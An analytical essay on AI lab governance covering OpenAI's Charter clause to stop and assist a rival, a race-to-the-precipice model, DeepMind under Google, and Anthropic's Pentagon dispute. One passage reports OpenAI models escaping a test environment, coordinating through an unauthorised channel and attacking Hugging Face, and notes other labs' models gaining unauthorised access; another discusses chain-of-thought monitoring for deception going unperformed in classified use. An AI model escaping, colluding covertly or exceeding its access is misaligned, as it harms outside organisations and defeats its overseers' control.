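The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged OpenAI's recapitalization plan, and they used that power to extract conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment by the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has weaker wording, in which the company agreed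 to publish the Charter, described as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission".

In their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaigners welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but pointed out that OpenAI would have to write the commitment into the new company's certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding, and had not done so. The attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them. But the California memorandum does not require OpenAI's nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before rewriting the Charter, as it must before agreeing to move the headquarters elsewhere.

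Altman published five new principles on 26 April 2026: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to stop competing. Altman (2026) comes closest in *Our principles*, where he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This describes a joint delay, after which OpenAI would continue. He promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not mention the Charter or explain what happened to the clause.

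A different clause about AGI disappeared at almost the same time. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that this provision appeared to end on 27 April. It did not address whether OpenAI should help a rival.

In a policy agenda dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones guiding its work. Its website still carried the full 2018 Charter that month, including the promise. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the 2025 agreements still oblige the company to follow the Charter. It asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm the commitment and describe how it would be carried out. So the promise had not lapsed by then, but OpenAI was no longer promoting it and had not published a procedure for keeping it.

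### Why fewer racers could mean more safety

The formal argument for such a promise is older than OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works as intended. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

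If the winner's AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it goes wrong, every team gets 0. The number *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know that the second lab is a distance *d* behind the leader. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second lab can overtake only by cutting its safety to just under *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore no better than letting the leader win if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader wants the most safety it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

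With a gap of 0.2 and a dislike of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the laggard withdraws and nobody else is near, the leader can take every precaution. The laggard then has no chance of winning, but its expected payoff more than doubles to 0.5.

| Situation | Gap to nearest competitor | Dislike (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Second lab's expected payoff |
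|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second lab races | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| Second lab withdraws, nobody else near | none near | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Second lab withdraws, third lab still racing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| Second lab races, but the labs get on well | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Second lab races and is almost level | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.05 |

A third lab removes much of the benefit of withdrawing, because the leader then has to stay ahead of that lab instead. When the labs get on well, withdrawing achieves nothing, since the leader is already fully safe. The promise is therefore most useful between labs that distrust each other, but a lab that distrusts its rival is the least likely to call that rival "value-aligned".

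These figures depend on the particular gaps between teams, but Armstrong and colleagues also calculate an average over the gaps that chance might produce. With a dislike of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 53 per cent risk of disaster for three teams and 42 per cent for two. Losing one competitor therefore lowers the risk by 11 percentage points, much less than in the best case in the table. They recommend reducing the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge.

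The one exception they found is that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats a large field. The effect can be small. With a dislike of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. AI labs publish test scores and outsiders rank their models, so the version in which teams know each other's capabilities is probably closer to reality.

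In this model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This is a problem for OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI can't tell when to stop competing without finding out how close its rival is to building AGI.

The model also leaves out commercial pressure. Its leader spends all its spare time on precautions once the competition has gone, but a real company might still hurry to start earning or to satisfy investors. The model treats all teams as equally good at safety, whereas OpenAI promised to help only a careful project. It also leaves out a second lab's value as an outside check on the first.

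### Keeping a lab out once it has stopped

Even in the model, a lab that withdraws has a reason to return. Once the leader has raised its safety to 1, a lab 0.2 behind could re-enter the race with its own safety just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of the 0.5 from staying out. A leader that foresees this will not slow down, and safety falls back to 0.4. Announcing that it had stopped would therefore achieve little if OpenAI kept its chips and staff together.

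This makes the "assist" half of the promise more important than it looks. If the laggard handed over enough researchers and computing power to widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.5, it would gain nothing by resuming competition, and the leader could stay at full safety.

The leader could also compensate the laggard for staying out. With nobody chasing it, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 1. It could give the laggard a share of its success worth 0.3, perhaps in profits or guaranteed access to the finished system, and still expect 0.7. The laggard would then expect 0.8, as much as it could get by breaking its promise. The laggard's bargaining power comes from its ability to keep racing, so it should agree on the terms before it hands over its chips. OpenAI's Charter leaves those terms to be settled later.

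Fear of disaster can also deter a laggard from racing. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of two states trying to build superintelligence. Each state can pause, or it can race and accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The paper confirms that nearly level states tend to race. But if both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, it is in each state's own interest to pause.

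Their idea changes the earlier example. Suppose a disaster has a payoff of −1.5 instead of 0. A laggard that returns to the race with safety of about 0.8 then expects 0.8 − (0.2 × 1.5), or 0.5, no more than it gets by staying out, so the leader could be fully safe without any promise from the laggard. If the payoff is −1, the leader's safety reaches only 0.8, so the promise would still help.

Roussel and colleagues also describe "subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is confident of its lead. The laggard is less afraid, sees a chance to catch up and races. A binding promise by the laggard would be valuable here, but the laggard would see it as against its own interests. The model has only two players, both states, so it can't show what a company with several competitors would do. But it suggests that convincing labs of the danger may work better than asking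 them to be generous.

### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In June 2025 Altman wrote about superintelligence on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz, in the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes, observed that under the Charter this was arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with other companies. If OpenAI's chief executive thought the final stage had begun, then the late race that the company had feared in 2018 was under way.

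The case looks better after the events of 2026. Anthropic had the best publicly available model in early December, by Sebastian Raschka's measure. Former OpenAI staff had founded the company after disputes that included this clause. OpenAI's safety record had also suffered. In July it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

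However, OpenAI promised to stop competing only if a particular rival was close to building AGI first. Altman was describing the progress of the technology, so his sentence does not satisfy the clause by itself. A lead on public tests in December is weak evidence that a rival is that close, because such leads last only months.

The companies also disagree about what counts as being ahead. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos, OpenAI told investors that its fast-growing computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI had an interest in saying this, but it may have been right about computing capacity even if Anthropic had the better model. When two labs are almost level, each can find a measure on which it leads. This makes the clause hardest to trigger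 in a close race, when stopping would help most. The table gives a race that close a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

Anthropic's record is also open to question. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The Charter does not require the safer project to have a perfect record, but a reluctant OpenAI could cite such incidents as a reason to refuse to stop competing. OpenAI also took some precautions while continuing to compete. In August it slowed its training while it prepared new safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

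If OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google would still be close behind, and the best Chinese open-weight models would be only months behind. These competitors weaken the case for stopping but do not defeat it. In the table, the leader's safety is only 0.6 if a third lab keeps racing, but that is still much better than 0.4.

Altman has a different objection to any plan that leaves one lab in front. He thinks it would be much better to spread the power of advanced AI widely than to let a handful of companies control it, and a lab formed by merging two others would have more power than either had before. OpenAI recognized this danger in 2018, when it promised in the same Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

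### Why nobody can make OpenAI stop

OpenAI has taken on obligations that it could hardly meet if it stopped competing. Microsoft owns 27 per cent of the company after investing $13.8 billion, the nonprofit owns 26 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Those investors paid for a company that sells leading models. Altman describes OpenAI as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, and its suppliers will expect payment even if OpenAI stops competing. An agreement in which one competitor leaves the market to help another could also break antitrust law.

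The nonprofit is the natural body to decide when the mission requires OpenAI to step aside. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone*, its account of the restructuring, that the nonprofit controls the business. But the nonprofit would lose a great deal of money if the business stopped competing. The campaign Not For Private Gain put the value of the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaigners warn that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. As of September, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

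Those directors might still have a duty to put the promise first. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when it decides "safety and security issues". If dropping out of a dangerous race is such an issue, the directors would have to ignore what it costs investors. If it is ordinary business strategy, they can weigh the investors' losses against the mission. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two.

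The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had resisted. However, neither attorney general mentions the committee having any power to order OpenAI to help a competitor.

A rival hoping for OpenAI's help is not a party to the California agreement, and disputes under it go to a San Francisco court. California would have a straightforward complaint if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, because OpenAI agreed to publish it. California would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI should have stopped competing on a particular date, because OpenAI wrote the test and decides when a rival has met it.

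## DeepMind inside Google

OpenAI has promised to help a safer rival but has never done so. DeepMind, a small London lab with similar worries about AGI, joined a far stronger company when Google bought it in January 2014. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee their technology and a ban on its military use. The board reportedly met once. In April 2026, with Hassabis running its AI research, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for any lawful purpose.

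### What DeepMind gained and what it asked for

DeepMind raised £2 million in an early funding round, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a long article on the two companies. The article gives Google's purchase price as $600 million, a 5,000 per cent return for the early investors. More important for the founders, Google could pay for years of research that earned nothing. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019 alone, roughly what Google had paid for the company, and Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent the lab. With that support, DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

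The founders could set conditions because Facebook, according to press reports, had also wanted to buy DeepMind, and they could choose the buyer that accepted their terms.

Neither company has published those terms. Hustad reported at the time, in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, that Google was setting up an ethics board as part of the deal. The evidence for the military ban comes mostly from later accounts. Turner (2026), a research scientist who joined long after the sale, calls the ban an explicit promise in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He also quotes an interviewer who told Hassabis that Hassabis had signed a contract ruling out military use. Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute that the contract existed.

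### The ethics board and the bid for autonomy

The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board and got only one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a newsletter post, quotes Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026. According to Kirsch, the board had one informal meeting in 2015, and the company then effectively abandoned it.

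The ethics board's meeting at SpaceX may have made the AI race worse. *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best AI developers in a single team. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting. Musk then helped found OpenAI, and Hassabis was angry that his guests had used what they heard. An ethics board has to know a lab's plans to be useful, but people with enough standing to restrain Google often have AI interests of their own.

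DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. The options had included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The details come from the Journal's reporting, but Hassabis later confirmed the negotiations to Mallaby. He had wanted a "trustless" arrangement, one that would hold even if Google's managers stopped caring about safety.

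DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. Google owned the company and its research and paid its bills, so the lab could not threaten to take its work to another buyer. Google had a fair reason to refuse, since it had spent heavily on the lab and might have lost control of the results just as they became valuable.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The merger gave him far more power inside Google, but it also made the 2014 conditions harder to apply. A ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology is much less clear when that technology is part of a product that two teams built and Google's cloud division sells.

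### Google's weapons pledge

For seven years Google had a public rule that prohibited some of what the military ban did. It adopted the rule in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company's new AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Turner notes that Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract the same year. DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention.

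Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He has since said that the principles haven't changed, because a project's benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that Hassabis changed the principles by removing the prohibitions. Turner is right, because banning uses in advance spares managers from having to weigh benefits against harms while a customer is pressing them.

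The Pentagon agreement followed in April 2026. According to the press reports that Turner quotes, it allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. It also says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, as Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* also reports. This wording comes from leaks, but the deal is official. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

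### Staff protests from 2024 to 2026

GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that about 200 DeepMind employees, or 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to drop its military contracts. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed a deal for such work anyway, and Fortune (2026) described the company's tone as defiant.

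DeepMind's British staff then tried to form what Nolan (2026) describes as the first union at a frontier AI lab. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that 98 per cent of DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted in favour. The staff want Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind's founders asked for a similar ethics body in 2014.

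Talks with management went badly. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between employers and unions, to trigger a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. By 1 December, Steinhorn expected about 1,200 London employees to vote soon (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). British law would oblige Google to negotiate with a recognised union, mainly over pay, hours and holidays, but would not oblige it to give up a contract.

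Turner resigned in June, and Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Google says that it reviews every public-sector contract against its policies and principles and that employees can raise concerns safely, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Kirsch says that many are afraid to because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company, according to Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*.

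### Whether influence from inside worked

Hassabis told Mallaby he had concluded from the failed negotiations that a board would probably fail when it mattered most, and that principles written years ahead would set the wrong limits. He decided to earn Google's trust instead, so that he would be involved when a safety question came up.

Being part of Google has had some benefits for DeepMind's safety work. In 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with cyberattacks, and the precautions the company intends to take as its models approach them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called for an American standards body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Politicians and rival labs would probably have listened less to the head of a small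 independent company. Google's internal review also sometimes stops projects. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg show that it withdrew after an ethics review, although Google's official reason was a lack of resources.

Turner tested this influence in the months before the Pentagon deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contracts that would require human control over each use of force and forbid AI profiling of people not already under investigation. A review body of senior staff would advise on each contract, and a yearly report to the company's AI employees would disclose any case in which managers overruled it. Turner messaged Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never got an evaluation, and Google signed the deal within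 the month.

Turner admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but Google could then have declined the contract. His stronger point is that Google signed a contract whose restrictions he considers weaker than OpenAI's. If Hassabis had much influence, one would expect tighter restrictions. He may have prevented something worse in private, though nobody outside Google can check. An outside board would also have struggled to stand up to Google, but its members could at least have resigned publicly without losing their salaries and shares.

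The deal may also weaken the safety framework. The framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. Turner expects the Pentagon to run Gemini on secure servers with no connection to Google, where by default nobody trained for this monitoring would do it. He is inferring this from how classified systems usually work, and Google describes the arrangement only as access to its commercial models. If he is right, Google's safety staff will know less about how the model behaves there than anywhere else, even though a failure there could do the most damage.

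This record suggests that Hassabis has real influence when safety requires little of Google, as with a published framework or a proposal for regulation. He had much less influence when Google was dealing with the American government. Independence would not have guaranteed a different result, since OpenAI, a separate company, signed a similar agreement. But Anthropic, also independent, was able to refuse, while DeepMind could not because the decision was Google's.

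Even after DeepMind lost its outside option, its researchers still had one, because they could leave. Turner guessed that Pichai would ignore 100 ordinary engineers but might listen to ten people who were hard to replace, or even one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had also signed the autonomous weapons pledge. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google, so the protests had some effect. Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to resign over the contract. When Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep them, which suggests that a threat to resign would have influenced him.

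A better contract in 2014 might also have preserved the lab's outside option, for example by giving the founders the right to buy DeepMind back if Google broke a condition. But by 2019 they would have needed someone else to cover losses of £477 million a year. The most likely funders were other technology giants, which would have had their own reasons to sell to the Pentagon.

### What Britain could have gained by blocking the sale

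Chatham House calls DeepMind's sale to Google a "cautionary tale" and describes Britain's failure to keep the company as a major strategic loss. The case supports the think tank's advice that governments should be able to block such takeovers.

Britain has had such a power since January 2022, when the National Security and Investment Act came into force. In 2014 ministers could step in only on a few grounds, and usually only if the target had annual British sales above £70 million. DeepMind had almost no sales. Ministers would also have had to see a small research company as a strategic asset well before its software beat a professional Go player, at a time when many people took the purchase as a compliment to British science.

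If the British government had blocked the sale to Google, DeepMind would still have needed somebody to pay for its computers and researchers. The government's main AI package of 2018 was worth almost £1 billion over several years, including private money, and DeepMind's losses in 2019 would have used up about half of it. American investors could have supplied the money, but they would probably have wanted a say over the company. The founders could also have left and started again in California, since the government could not have stopped them from resigning. Britain would probably have ended up with a smaller and slower DeepMind that still depended on foreign money.

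Blocking the sale might have benefited safety in one way, by giving Musk less reason to start a rival. He was alarmed that Google's co-founder Larry Page thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Others would still have had commercial reasons to enter the race.

A government with the power to block a sale can also approve it with conditions. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016, it gave legally binding undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Britain and double its British workforce within five years. DeepMind's founders never had anyone outside Google who could enforce their conditions, and similar undertakings from Google would have given them that.

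Ministers might not have chosen the founders' conditions, however. Britain's armed forces want AI too, so the government had little reason to insist on a ban on military use. It would more likely have asked for jobs, which Britain kept anyway, since DeepMind still has its headquarters in London. A guaranteed right to keep using DeepMind's models if an American government ordered Google to withdraw them would have been more valuable, but hardly anybody would have thought to ask for that in 2014.

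## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic, which unlike DeepMind has no parent company, refused in February 2026 to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. Although Anthropic is technically a leading lab, it is much weaker than the government whose laws it works under.

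### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

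That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, on 9 January, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would then have broken a general rule.

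A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either of the prohibited uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide doubtful cases.

An Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon official Emil Michael cited the question as evidence of hostility. But before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, had told it that Anthropic did not object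 to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

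Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

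### What the designation does to customers

Hegseth's announcement would have barred military contractors from using Claude even in unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's advertisements. Neither of the two laws he relied on authorizes a ban that broad. These were section 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Using these powers, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in their work for the Pentagon.

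Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, which left the vast majority of them unaffected. Contractors find it hard to tell which uses count. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or another company's program that includes Claude. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because that is easier than working out which uses are banned.

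More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

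The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. If Anthropic's estimate was right, the government had made refusal at least twenty times as expensive as losing the contract alone, because it also threatened sales outside the contract. A supplier that expects this treatment is much less free to refuse than its contract suggests.

Anthropic survived comfortably. The appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by September, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes a surge in public use of Claude. A small company that sold mostly to the government could not have counted on either.

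### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

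The FASCSA case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, reasoning that judges should be slow to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict" to spare one company a financial loss (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

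FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add something to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" in its broad, neutral sense. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

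The majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a military operation would break its terms. Both incidents look weaker given the facts in Lin's order. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had said that Anthropic did not object to the operation. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and it gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security.

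By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivering it. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply a changed version later. At a hearing in May, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas had said that the Pentagon would need a new model within three months and that it would be totally different from the current one. This is his best point, because although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, tests cover only some situations and could miss a rare refusal. But that is true of every company's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

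Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and so should cover only deceptive or subversive ones. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the defence secretary or risk being called a security threat. National Law Review adds that a software company could now qualify as a threat because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

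A foreign government could apply the majority's reasoning to its own American suppliers. The Pentagon runs a copy of the model that Anthropic cannot change. If a supplier's influence over the next version is a security risk even there, the risk is greater for a ministry in Oslo or Seoul that uses a model on the supplier's computers.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to* (2026), Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon moved against it only when it rejected the contract term. Lin replies in effect that the restrictions had also existed for years without complaint, and that nobody called the company a risk until the quarrel became public. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon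 wanted a different supplier, but not why the government would ban Claude in civilian agencies. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which better supports Lin's view that speech played a part.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that such requests usually fail but that this one has a better chance, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026), and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled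 by then, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors did for it, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's business elsewhere.

### Should a company limit what an army does with its product?

Unlike Amodei, the government that commands the armed forces is elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's best reply is that it claimed a say only over its own product, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This reply depends on other suppliers being available. If only three companies made good enough models and all three kept the same restriction, they would in practice be setting military policy, and the government would have a stronger case for overruling them.

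The military's need for reliability is a more practical reason to defer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles could not wait for that call. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions on Claude Gov, so the officer could have gone ahead and left any legal dispute for later. That answers the fear of a sudden shutdown, though a military that intends to honour its contracts would still have to plan around the restrictions.

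Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind AI. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model might follow everyone in those records, whereas a few analysts could follow only a few people. The natural reply is that Congress should change the law, because a company's rule binds only its own customers and the company can drop it, as Google dropped its weapons pledge. But Congress may take years, and until it acts, "all lawful uses" would include any use Congress has not yet considered.

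Amodei also said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His side's best answer to Amodei is that a company may refuse a contract on grounds of conscience, but may not take the money and keep control. But Anthropic did decline the business on the terms offered, and the government still punished it.

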